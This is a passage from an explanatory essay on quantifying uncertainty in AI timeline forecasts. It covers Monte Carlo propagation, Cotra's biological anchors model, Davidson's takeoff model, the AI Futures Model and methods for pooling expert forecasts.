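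A critic argued that a lognormal was the wrong curve for a doubling time and suggested an inverse Gaussian, another skewed distribution. An inverse Gaussian with the same mean and variance has 10th and 90th percentiles of 0.44 and 18.7 months, so changing the curve makes little difference over most of the range. The change does matter for the most extreme draws, because the probability of doubling every three days or faster is 0.03% under the inverse Gaussian and 0.75% under the lognormal. The critic also argued that many of the early dates came from the width of the range rather than from any evidence of rapid growth, which seems to me more important than the choice of curve.

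A forecaster can guard against this by asking what would have to happen for progress to double every two weeks. Companies need time to train and test each new system, which limits how short the doubling time can be.

### Shapes, tails and linked inputs

Three shapes cover most cases. A lognormal distribution suits a quantity that is the product of many uncertain factors, none of which dominates. A log-uniform distribution gives every order of magnitude between two limits the same probability, which suits a forecaster who can defend the limits but has no reason to favour any value between them. A mixture combines the distributions from rival theories, weighted by how likely each theory is. It suits a dispute in which one side or the other is probably right and intermediate values have little support.

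In the invented example, all three shapes can have the same 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile for G (2, 6 and 18). The mixture here gives equal weight to a theory centred on 3 and a theory centred on 12:

| Shape | G below 1 | G from 4.5 to 8 | G above 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 1.8% | 26% | 3.0% |
| Log-uniform, from 1.5 to 24 | 0% | 21% | 0% |
| Mixture, centred on 3 and 12 | 0.6% | 18% | 1.4% |

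At a growth rate of 0.6, a G below 1 means a wait of under 20 months and a G above 30 means one of over 50 years. The three stated percentiles don't determine these tails, so the forecaster has to set them on other grounds. Evidence may rule out very low values, because the milestone would already have happened if companies had met the requirement. At the high end, the forecaster can reserve some probability in case every theory in the mixture is wrong.

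The last step is to record which inputs are correlated. A larger neural network, for example, usually needs more training data as well as more computation for each piece of data. If the simulation draws the network's size and the amount of data separately, it will produce too few cases in which both are large, and its range of outputs will be too narrow.

### Biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used all of these methods on a single input. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. She considered six hypotheses, each of which takes its estimate from a fact about biology:

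| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, learning from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, learning from hours or days at a time | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
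| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, learning from months or years at a time | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains' computation since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | Not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime and evolution anchors are simple products. A brain performing 10^15 FLOP a second for a billion seconds performs 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this about a thousandfold because artificial systems learn less efficiently than children, and a later adjustment brought the median to 10^28. For evolution, she assumed 10^21 creatures alive at any time, each with a nematode-like nervous system performing 10^4 FLOP a second, which gives 10^41 FLOP over 10^16 seconds.

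The three horizon anchors use a longer formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time in which the model takes in as much as a person does in one second. Cotra centred F on 10^16, ten times her estimate for the brain. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. The rest of the formula gives the number of such stretches needed to train a model with P parameters. K and α come from experiments on smaller models.

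The horizon length was her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, so she split the range from 1 to 10^9 seconds into three log-uniform pieces, each spanning three orders of magnitude. Links between inputs, such as F and P, also matter. A bigger model needs more data, so raising F tenfold raises the training computation about a hundredfold.

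Cotra set the two far tails separately. At the low end, she gave practically no probability to requirements below 10^23 FLOP, about what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game *StarCraft II*. She also reduced the probability of values up to 10^27. She reasoned that if so little computation were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model, or at least one with a massive economic effect. The cut removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

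At the high end, she assigned a 10% probability to requirements above the evolution anchor and treated that outcome as no transformative AI this century. She thought 25% would also be defensible, but could not see how anyone would defend 50%.

According to Epoch AI's summary, the model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The 10% reserve keeps the total from ever passing 90%. If the reserve were 25% and the other weights were scaled down to match, the figures would be about 7%, 39% and 65%.

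Critics found the evolution anchor absurd, since the computation in worms' nervous systems has no obvious bearing on how hard intelligence is to build. Scott Alexander's February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, answers that the extreme anchors cancel out and that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the estimates. The arithmetic supports this for the middle of the distribution, since the weighted average of the six exponents is 34.6 and the medium-horizon anchor's is 34.5. But the anchors don't cancel out in the tails. The lifetime and short-horizon anchors, with 25% of the weight, supply much of the probability of an early date, so a reader who distrusts them has reason to distrust the 8% for 2030 as well.

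### One number for algorithmic progress

The model also used growth rates to turn the requirement into dates. It assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and that, from 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years. It also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. The requirement had a distribution covering well over ten orders of magnitude, but algorithmic progress had a single value for each anchor, and those values were close together.

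In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Cotra wrote that she had done very little research into algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main component. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, with 44 times less computation. That means the computation needed had halved about every 16 months. The time software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems had halved every 13 months for two decades. A colleague's reading of an older survey of six fields gave halving times of 13 to 36 months.

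She then chose slower rates than most of this evidence suggested. She reasoned that researchers had been working directly on those narrow benchmarks, while nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative model, and that such a model might need advances in several areas at once.

Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic efficiency actually grew about threefold a year, so the compute requirement halved every 7.6 months. Astral Codex Ten attributes the error to the choice of task, which was matching AlexNet, an easy one. Measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between an easy task, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, and a hard one.

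The retrospective also says that Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. The 10.7-fold figure is Epoch AI's, the product of 3.6-fold growth in physical computation and threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency. The 3.6-fold figure attributed to Cotra looks like a slip, since it matches Epoch AI's figure for physical computation alone. Cotra's own rates for the years after 2025 multiply to about 2.4-fold, so the forecast was further off than the retrospective suggests, and the error was less concentrated in one input. Measured in orders of magnitude, Cotra's low estimate of algorithmic progress accounts for a little over half of the shortfall in yearly growth, and the low estimate of growth in physical computation accounts for the rest.

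A re-run of a related model points the same way. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended the biological anchors approach to allow for AI speeding up AI research, and got full automation of the economy in about 2040. John Crox updated that model in 2025. Astral Codex Ten reports that with Epoch AI's numbers it gives AGI in 2030, but Crox had changed both the growth rates and the training requirement. The faster growth alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also estimated that the AI of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, so he cut the training requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. That change alone moved the date to 2032, and the two together moved it to late 2028. The 2030 figure is the average of three scenarios, in which full automation arrives in 2026, in 2027 or 2028, and in 2035. Correcting the growth rates therefore explains only about half of the difference.

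### Whether a range would have helped

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised the model in 2022 for using fixed halving times for compute prices and algorithmic requirements. He thought they should have been distributions that change over time, and that fixing them made the model overconfident. Astral Codex Ten agrees, and suggests that with distributions a formal sensitivity analysis might have identified algorithmic progress as crucial and given more weight to very early dates.

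The probability a model gives to a fast halving time depends on how wide the range is. If Cotra had used the 13 and 36 months in her sources as the 10th and 90th percentiles of a lognormal, the chance of a halving time of 7.6 months or less would have been 0.4%. Making that range 2.5 times as wide on a logarithmic scale, which corrects for the narrowest ranges that Soll and Klayman found, raises the chance to 15%. Hobbhahn, a critic who had seen the problem and had two more years of data, still chose halving times that were too slow. His best guess was 16 to 19 months, and even his aggressive version used 12 to 16.

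The model also limited how much better algorithms could help in total. For the medium-horizon anchor, the limit was three orders of magnitude by 2100. The model's template starts with a training run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, which leaves 7.9 orders of magnitude to reach that anchor's median. Treating the limit as a hard stop, and using the model's rates for prices and spending, the wait from 2025 is:

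| Halving time from better algorithms | With the limit | Without the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months, as in the model | 18.7 years | 18.7 years |
| 13 months | 18.0 years | 14.4 years |
| 7.6 months | 18.0 years | 10.6 years |

With the limit in place, even the true rate brings this anchor's date forward by only about eight months. A sensitivity analysis of the halving time alone would have made that input look unimportant, so Cotra would have needed a range on the limit too.

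Asking other forecasters would not have helped either. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* used predictions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants included superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Combining their median figures for hardware costs, spending and algorithmic efficiency with Cotra's own training requirements moved the model's median from 2050 to about 2090. Widening the range to include their views would have extended it mostly in the wrong direction. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* traces much of the difference to the halving time of compute prices and gives the tournament's figures little weight because its forecasts for 2024 and 2030 already looked so wrong.

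The crude test of dividing every input by three would have done better. It shortens a halving time of 24 months to 8, which is very close to what happened. If the forecaster also relaxes the limit, the wait falls from nearly 19 years to 11. That would have been a reason to spend more time on algorithmic progress, though it could not have shown that the fast value was the likely one.

### Whether a distribution claims too much

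Some critics think that precise distributions are a mistake. A forecaster may have no good reason to choose between a median of 40 and a median of 50. A forecaster who then writes down 45 and fits a curve to it, they argue, is claiming knowledge he or she lacks. An industry analyst faced a similar problem in 2015 when forecasting the market for carbon fibre in cars. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed by more than a factor of a thousand, so the analyst reported that fact and offered a flowchart of possible developments instead of a number.

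The objection holds for the decimals, but it applies even more strongly to single values. A fixed halving time of two years is a distribution of zero width, which implies more knowledge than any curve would. Leaving out the number can work when readers only need to prepare for several possibilities, but it works less well when they must decide how much to spend on each one, because they then have to supply their own probabilities.

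Karnofsky makes a more modest defence in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of Cotra's method but still finds it useful for setting rough limits on the date. The early limit has not held up well, though. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the present median forecast.

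Forecasters can answer the objection by running the model with every distribution they find equally reasonable and reporting the range of results. In the invented example, suppose the forecaster cannot choose between medians of 5, 6 and 7 for the gap and keeps the same lognormal spread around each. With growth fixed at 0.6, the chance of a wait under four years is 20%, 14% or 11%. It is then fair to report the forecaster's belief as "between 11% and 20%", but not as "14.3%".

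## Running the ranges through the model

In the invented example, the 80% ranges for the gap G (2 to 18 orders of magnitude) and the growth rate g (0.3 to 1.2 a year) don't by themselves give a probability for any date. To find the chance of arrival within three years, the forecaster has to work out which combinations of G and g produce a wait that short, and how likely those combinations are. Statisticians call this step propagation, which means carrying the distributions of all the inputs through the model to get a distribution of its output.

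### Drawing the inputs at random

Monte Carlo simulation does this by brute force. For each draw, the computer picks a random number between 0 and 1 for G and treats it as a percentile. A random number of 0.10 gives a G of 2, 0.50 gives 6 and 0.90 gives 18, with the lognormal curve supplying the values in between. A separate random number sets g in the same way. Four draws might look like this:

| Random number for G | G | Random number for g | g | Wait in years |
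|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 3.9 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 4.8 |
| 0.85 | 14.6 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 26.4 |
| 0.08 | 1.8 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 2.7 |
| 0.55 | 6.7 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 17.9 |

After thousands of draws, the computer sorts the waits from shortest to longest. The wait a tenth of the way through the list is the 10th percentile, and the one in the middle is the median. The share of waits under three years is the chance of arrival within three years.

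One of the four waits above is under three years, but four draws are far too few to conclude that the chance of such a wait is 25%. If the true chance is 12%, an estimate from 40 draws will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, and one from 10,000 draws by about 0.3. The charts for METR's eight-parameter model show 40 draws each, which is enough to see how much the outcomes vary but too few to estimate a probability reliably. Extra draws reduce only this sampling error, not the error from a badly chosen range.

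### The exact answer for the example

T = G / g is simple enough to solve without a computer, because taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

ln T = ln G − ln g

If G and g are independent and lognormal, their logarithms follow bell curves, and so does the difference between those logarithms. T is therefore lognormal too, with a median of 6 / 0.6, or 10 years.

The spread of T comes from the spreads of G and g. On a bell curve, the 90th percentile is 1.282 standard deviations above the median. The 90th percentile of G is three times its median, so the standard deviation of ln G is ln 3 / 1.282, or 0.857. For g the factor is two, which gives 0.541. When two quantities are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up, even if one quantity is subtracted from the other:

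standard deviation of ln T = √(0.857² + 0.541²) = 1.01

The 90th percentile of T is then 10 × e^(1.282 × 1.01), or about 37 years, and the 10th percentile is 2.7 years. Three years is 1.19 standard deviations below the median on the logarithmic scale, so the chance of arrival within three years is 12%. The chance of arrival within five years is 25%, and the chance that arrival takes more than 30 years is 14%.

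The central row of the scenario table gave a wait of 10 years, so a reader who saw only that row would find no chance of arrival within three years. The fast row gave 1.7 years by combining two inputs that each had a one-in-ten chance of being that favourable. There is only a 1% chance that both are, but the chance of a wait that short is 4%. This is because other combinations are just as fast, such as a G of 1 with ordinary growth. By symmetry, there is also a 4% chance of a wait longer than the slow row's 60 years. The fast and slow rows therefore span a 92% range, though a reader might take it for an 80% range.

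The weighted version of the table came closer to the full distributions for some dates. It gives a 19% chance of a wait under four years, and the full distributions give 18%. But it gives only a 6% chance of a wait under three years, compared with 12% from the full distributions, because only one of the nine cells falls below three years. Using three values per input is a rough approximation, and its accuracy depends on the date in question.

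Putting a distribution on only one input understates the tails. The chance of arrival within three years is 8% if g is fixed at 0.6 and only G varies, and 1% if G is fixed at 6 and only g varies. When both vary, it is 12%. Adding uncertainty about g to uncertainty about G thus raises the three-year chance from 8% to 12%, without any evidence that progress is faster than the forecaster thought. It also raises the chance of a wait of more than 30 years from 10% to 14%. The extra probability at both ends is right if the forecaster really is that unsure about g. Some people find it suspicious that ignorance seems to produce a more alarming forecast, but any objection should be to the range for g.

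### Means, medians and central inputs

The mean wait in the example is 16.7 years, well above the median of 10. In a lognormal distribution, a wait half as long as the median is as likely as one twice as long, but the first is 5 years shorter than the median and the second is 10 years longer. The long waits pull up the mean, so there is a 69% chance that the milestone arrives before the mean date. The most likely wait is much shorter, at 3.6 years. A forecaster could truthfully summarize this distribution as 4, 10 or 17 years, so it helps to know whether a headline figure is the mode, median or mean.

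Putting the mean of each input into the model does not give the mean of the output either. The mean of G is 8.7 and the mean of g is 0.69, which gives 12.5 years.

Putting in the medians gives the median wait here, but only because both inputs are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale and the formula is a plain division. Suppose instead that there are two independent routes to the milestone, each with the same distribution of waits as before, and that whichever comes first counts. With central inputs, the model still gives 10 years. But one of the two routes will usually be faster than its median, so the median wait for the first arrival is 5.8 years. If the milestone needs both routes to succeed, central inputs again give 10 years, but the median is 17.4. Most real timeline models contain a similar complication, such as a feedback loop or a bottleneck, so a run at best-guess inputs may be quite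 far from the median of the simulation.

### Inputs that move together

So far, the random number for G has had no effect on the one for g. If the inputs are related, the variance of ln T needs another term, where ρ is the correlation between ln G and ln g:

variance of ln T = 0.857² + 0.541² − 2 × ρ × 0.857 × 0.541

The median wait stays at 10 years whatever the correlation, but the tails change a lot:

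| Correlation (ρ) | 10th percentile | 90th percentile | Within 3 years | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.1 years | 48 years | 16% | 18% |
| 0 | 2.7 years | 37 years | 12% | 14% |
| +0.5 | 3.8 years | 26 years | 5% | 7% |

With a negative correlation, small gaps tend to come with fast growth and large gaps with slow growth, so very early and very late arrival dates both become more likely. That could happen if a small gap means AI is already useful enough to attract investment and speed up research. With a positive correlation, the effects of the two inputs on the arrival date partly cancel out. Uncertainty about the unit of measurement could cause a positive correlation. A way of counting algorithmic progress that exaggerates every improvement will exaggerate both how fast effective compute is growing and how much more the milestone needs.

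The three-year chance is about three times as high in the first row as in the last, although every row uses the same ranges for G and g. Forecasters rarely have data on such correlations, because transformative AI has not yet arrived. Leaving a correlation out amounts to setting it at zero, which is also a guess. Forecasters should at least decide whether each important correlation is more likely to be positive or negative, and show the result for more than one value.

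### A precedent from astronomy

The best-known case outside AI in which simulation overturned a conclusion from point estimates concerns extraterrestrial life. The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way by multiplying seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins and the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. Plausible-looking values often give a large number, which makes it puzzling that astronomers have found none. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argued that the puzzle comes from using a single number for each factor.

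"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" begins with a toy example in which nine factors multiply together to give the probability that a civilisation arises at any one star. Each factor is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 0.2. Using the point estimate of 0.1 for each gives a probability of one in a billion per star. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that means 100 civilisations on average and a 3.7 × 10^−44 chance of an empty galaxy. Drawing the nine factors at random from their ranges instead gives an empty galaxy 21% of the time.

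The average number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations, but in the simulation the median is only about 9, because a minority of draws with very large numbers pulls the average up. It is not that unusual for several factors to be low at once, and that is enough to leave the galaxy empty. The point estimates therefore give the right average but put the probability of an empty galaxy more than 42 orders of magnitude too low.

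Sandberg and colleagues then tried this with real estimates in two ways. First, they collected the values other researchers had published for each factor and recombined them at random. Second, they wrote down their own distributions, most of which were log-uniform, such as 100 to 10 billion years for how long a civilisation stays detectable.

| Source of the inputs | Mean number of civilisations | Median | Chance that the number is below 1 |
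|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimates, recombined | 53 million | 100 | 30% |
| Their own distributions | 27 million | 0.32 | 52% |

Of the original published estimates, 64% were above 100. Anyone who took one of those at face value would have thought an empty galaxy practically impossible.

Nearly all of the second result depends on one input, the rate at which life begins on a habitable planet. Sandberg and colleagues gave this rate a lognormal distribution with a median of one event per planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. When they set every other factor to the most optimistic value in the literature, the chance that the number is below one was still 41%. Raising the median rate by ten orders of magnitude also made little difference, because the low tail extends much further than that.

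They argued for such a wide range because nobody knows how much of a young planet's surface could host the necessary chemistry or how long that chemistry would take, and because small differences in the size of the first self-copying molecules could change the rate enormously. But a reader who thinks 50 orders of magnitude is absurd has no reason to accept the 52%. They treated the factors as uncorrelated in the main calculation, and found only a modest effect when they tested two possible links between them, such as life spreading from one planet to another.

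In the timeline example, the point estimates also miss an outcome that is fairly likely in the simulation, but the effect is much smaller. No input to a timeline model is uncertain by anything like 50 orders of magnitude, and the formula divides one exponent by a growth rate instead of multiplying many factors.

### Davidson's best guess and his simulation

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) includes a best-guess run and a simulation of the same model. The model estimates the date of full automation and the length of the takeoff, which Davidson defines as the time AI takes to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020) to being able to automate all of them.

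He first estimated the length of the takeoff by dividing a gap in effective compute by its growth rate. He thought automating all tasks would need about 4 orders of magnitude more effective compute than automating 20% of them, though anything from 1 to 8 seemed possible. With growth of about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, the takeoff would last 8 years. A more careful treatment of human investment lengthened it to about 12. Letting AI speed up research and the economy along the way shortened it to about 5 in the best-guess run.

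For the simulation, Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs:

| | Best-guess run | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year AI can automate all cognitive tasks | 2044 | 2029 | 2043 | 2100 or later |
| Length of takeoff in years | 5 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |

The takeoff figures cover only the runs that reach full automation by 2100.

The median date is within a year of the best guess, but the median takeoff is much shorter, for two reasons that Davidson gives. First, some draws combined a low training requirement with a wide gap, which falsely implied that the AI of 2023 could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research and development. In these cases, the simulation kept the training requirement and redrew the other inputs until the implication disappeared. This removed many of the wide gaps and lowered the median gap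 from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3, which shortened the median takeoff to about 4 years. Second, in some draws AI research was easier to automate than other work, so AI was already speeding up its own development considerably when the takeoff began. This shortened the median takeoff further, to about 3 years.

The close match on dates may be partly luck. The 2044 figure leaves out the possibility that an AI could make up for less training by thinking for longer. Davidson estimated that including this effect would bring the best guess forward by about five years. He included it when he ranked the model's inputs by importance, so the simulation probably included it too.

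Redrawing inputs that contradict known facts is good practice, and it matters most for the early tail. If the forecaster in the invented example could rule out every G below 1, the chance of arrival within three years would fall from 12% to about 10%. Davidson did not redraw the training requirement, because the biological anchors model had already cut the requirement's low values for the same reason. Redrawing it would have counted the same evidence twice.

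Davidson also built in correlations. Low training requirements tended to come with faster growth in investment, because spending is easier to multiply from a low base. Like the negative correlation in the example, this fattens both tails. He suspected that he had made the correlations too strong and the extreme outcomes too common.

The shape of his input distributions had the opposite effect. Each input had a conservative, a best-guess and an aggressive value. Half of the draws came from a log-uniform distribution between the first two values and half from one between the last two, so no draw could fall outside the range. In the invented example, treating the 10th and 90th percentiles of G and g as hard limits would cut the chance of arrival within three years from 12% to 6%. Hard limits are appropriate only if the forecaster would be astonished to see a value outside them, and most people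 asked for a low and a high value do not give values that extreme.

In a small scenario table in the same work, full automation arrives in 2038, 2044 and 2050 for training requirements of about 10^33, 10^36 and 10^39 FLOP, with the gap widening from 3 to 6 orders of magnitude. These dates span 12 years, while the simulation's 80% range spans more than 70. The table leaves out much of the uncertainty because it keeps the other inputs at their best guesses and varies training requirements by only six orders of magnitude, much less than the simulation does.

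Davidson reran the simulation for readers who thought his training requirements were too high. Lowering the median requirement by about five orders of magnitude, to 10^31 FLOP, moved the median date from 2043 to 2033 and the 90th percentile from after 2100 to 2054. The simulation shows which dates follow from each belief about the training requirement, but not which belief is right.

### The AI Futures Model

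The AI Futures Project's simulation tracks effective compute month by month. Its main inputs are the leading company's computing power and number of human researchers, the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute, and how much harder software becomes to improve further. Automated coding speeds up research, which makes software more efficient. More efficient software raises effective compute, which allows more automation.

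The simulation also needs to know how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. In August, Lifland and colleagues set this requirement in three ways:

- From coding uplift, they used the present uplift and its doubling time to work out how quickly coding is becoming automated, and read off the level at which AI could do all of it.
- From task length, they extrapolated the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete until it reached a level they thought an Automated Coder would need. This was the only method in the original model.
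- From revenue, they extrapolated the leading AI developer's yearly revenue as its models improve, and guessed how much it would be earning when it had just built an Automated Coder.

The simulation combines the three methods in a mixture, which is a weighted average of their probabilities of arrival by each date. The forecasters gave uplift the most weight. For example, if uplift has half the weight and gives a 40% chance of arrival by some date, while the other two methods have a quarter each and give 20%, the mixture gives 30%. One method can also determine a whole tail of the mixture. If a method with a quarter of the weight gives a 40% chance of arrival after 2050 and the other two give 0%, the mixture gives 10%, so its 90th percentile is 2050.

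Kokotajlo's point estimates in the three-input uplift model gave May 2028, but his median in the August forecasts was November 2027. The full simulation allows for AI speeding up its own development, so uplift doubles faster as the milestone approaches.

The three forecasters' percentiles look different as waits from mid-August 2026, because the ratios between them can then show how skewed each distribution is:

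| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Median ÷ 10th | 90th ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 5 months | 15 months | 44 months | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Halstead | 5 months | 29 months | 281 months | 5.8 | 9.7 |
| Lifland | 10 months | 41 months | 530 months | 4.1 | 12.9 |

For a lognormal distribution, the last two columns would be equal, and Kokotajlo's nearly are. Lifland's and Halstead's distributions have much longer late tails than a lognormal would. Extending the early half of each symmetrically would put the 90th percentile in about August 2040 for both, instead of October 2070 for Lifland and January 2050 for Halstead.

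Slowing growth is probably part of the reason. In METR's simpler model, which roughly copies the AI Futures Model's assumptions about computing power after 2030, computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, twofold in 2030 and only 1.25-fold a year by 2058. A draw that has not reached the milestone by 2030 therefore covers the rest of the gap more slowly. In the invented example, if g halves after five years, the 10th percentile stays at 2.7 years, but the median rises from 10 years to 15 and the 90th percentile from 37 to 68.

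The forecasters also used their judgement to adjust the output. Halstead's simulation gave nearly a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2035, which Halstead thought was too high and cut to 80%. Halstead's 2050 figure is therefore mostly a judgement about what the simulation leaves out. Kokotajlo made his forecast slightly more confident than his simulation's output because the three methods had given such similar results. The forty-year disagreement about the late tail, from 2030 to 2070, is therefore partly about how far to trust the model, and no set of input ranges would remove it.

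Agreement between the early tails made them look more solid but did not make them right. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's simulation had given this less than a 4% chance.

### Finding the input that drives the spread

In the invented example, the variance of ln T is 1.03. The gap, G, contributes 0.73 of this, or about 72%, and g contributes 0.29. Halving the standard deviation of ln G would lower the chance of arrival within three years from 12% to 4%, while halving that of ln g would lower it only to 9%.

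Few models can be separated into parts this neatly, but a simulation allows a similar test. The forecaster holds one input at its median, draws all the others as before and sees how much the range of dates shrinks. This also shows whether different inputs drive the early and late tails. The test is better than varying one input with all the others fixed, because an input may matter only when another has an unusual value. In the biological anchors model, for instance, the limit on algorithmic progress hid the effect of its halving time.

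In the example, a typical draw with a wait of three years has a gap G of about 2.5, near its 16th percentile, and a growth rate g of about 0.85, near its 74th. An early arrival would therefore typically combine a fairly small gap with fairly fast growth, without either being extreme.

Davidson ranked his inputs by moving each from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The training requirement had the largest effect on the length of the takeoff, followed by the gap, the loss of efficiency when more researchers work in parallel, and the amount of progress produced by each increase in software research. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which accompanied the work, calls this sensitivity analysis "superficial". It is useful as a first pass, but it doesn't test combinations of inputs.

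METR held each input of its simpler model at a series of values, drew the others at random and plotted the median year in which AI automates 99% of AI research and development. Two inputs changed the median most: how much harder software improvements become as software advances, and how much more efficient AI must become to automate further tasks. The relative importance of human labour and computing power hardly changed it, because both grow quickly in the model. The chart plots only medians, so it doesn't show which inputs drive the tails.

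In METR's model, even a high value for the first of the two main inputs moves the median date only to 2034. The second input is the factor by which AI's efficiency must grow to go from automating 50% of tasks to 73%. It has to exceed 37, near the top of its range, before the median passes 2036. METR therefore reasons that a date after 2036 would need high values of both inputs. The model seldom produces that combination, because it draws the inputs independently from triangular distributions, in which the probability falls to zero at each end of the range. One reader found the model implausibly confident that 99% automation would come before 2040. If whatever makes software hard to improve also makes the remaining tasks hard to automate, the two inputs are correlated, and late dates are more likely than the simulation suggests.

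## Combining several experts' forecasts

Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland used the same simulation in August but put the 90th percentile for the Automated Coder in 2030, 2050 and 2070 respectively. Anyone who wants a single distribution has to choose a rule for pooling their forecasts. The choice matters mostly where experts disagree, and they disagree a lot about transformative AI. Averaging the three waits puts the pooled 90th percentile in May 2050, while averaging the logarithms of the waits puts it in March 2042. At the 10th percentile, where the three nearly agree, both rules give late February or early March 2027.

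The general case for pooling forecasts is good. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* cites a 1989 review by Robert Clemen, who found that combined predictions were almost always more accurate. Statisticians have argued more about how to combine forecasts than about whether to.

### Four ways to average

Let Fᵢ(t) be expert i's probability that the milestone arrives within t years, and let wᵢ be the weight on that expert, with the weights adding up to 1. The linear pool averages the probabilities:

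F(t) = Σ wᵢ Fᵢ(t)

The log-odds pool averages on a different scale. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so 80% is odds of 4. The pool takes the geometric mean of the experts' odds and converts it back:

odds(t) = Π oddsᵢ(t)^wᵢ, and F(t) = odds(t) / (1 + odds(t))

Quantile averaging works on dates instead of probabilities. If Qᵢ(p) is the wait at expert i's percentile p, the pooled wait is either the average in years or the average in log years:

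Q(p) = Σ wᵢ Qᵢ(p), or ln Q(p) = Σ wᵢ ln Qᵢ(p)

On a chart with years on the horizontal axis and cumulative probability on the vertical axis, the linear pool averages the experts' curves vertically, while quantile averaging averages them horizontally.

Suppose one expert has a median wait of 3 years and another a median of 30. Both forecasts are lognormal, with a standard deviation of 0.7 on the logarithmic scale, and both experts get equal weight:

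| | Within 5 years | 5 to 30 years | After 30 years | Median | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early expert alone | 77% | 23% | 0.05% | 3 years | 1.2 to 7.4 years |
| Late expert alone | 0.5% | 49% | 50% | 30 years | 12 to 74 years |
| Linear pool | 39% | 36% | 25% | 9.5 years | 1.7 to 54 years |
| Averaging log years | 18% | 77% | 5% | 9.5 years | 3.9 to 23 years |
| Log-odds pool | 12% | 86% | 2% | 9.5 years | 4.7 to 19 years |
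| Averaging years | 4% | 76% | 20% | 16.5 years | 6.7 to 40 years |

For the five-year log-odds figure, 77% converts to odds of 3.3 and 0.5% to odds of 0.0053. Their product is 0.0174, and its square root is 0.132, which corresponds to a probability of 12%.

Three of the rules give the same median, 9.5 years, but the probabilities they give for arrival within five years differ by a factor of three, and those for arrival after 30 years differ by a factor of eleven. Reporting only the median would hide these differences.

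The choice of unit matters as much here as it did for growth rates. Averaging years gives the late expert most of the influence, because 30 is much larger than 3. It produces the same mean wait as the linear pool, 21 years, but assigns almost no probability to early arrival.

The strangest result is in the column for 5 to 30 years, a window that has an 86% chance in the log-odds pool even though neither expert gives it even 50%. Although the experts disagree by a factor of ten, the pooled forecast is also narrower, and so more confident, than either of theirs. Its 90th percentile is 4 times its 10th, while for each expert the ratio is 6.

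The log-odds pool also gives different answers depending on how the forecaster divides up the question. The 86% for the middle window comes from pooling the chances of arrival by year 5 and by year 30, then subtracting the first result from the second. Pooling the experts' odds for that window directly gives 35%. If the forecaster pools all three windows separately, the results total 49% and must be rescaled to add up to 100%. The linear pool's probabilities always add up to 100%, and it gives 36% for the middle window either way.

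### What the rules assume about the disagreement

Drawing a date from the linear pool is equivalent to tossing a coin to choose an expert and then drawing a date from that expert's forecast. The pool's variance is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means. In the example, measured in log years, these are 0.49 and 1.33, so disagreement accounts for 73% of the total. On the logarithmic scale, the pool has one peak near 3 years and another near 30. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of half a century of research, a linear pool can be lopsided or have several peaks even when every forecast in it is a bell curve.

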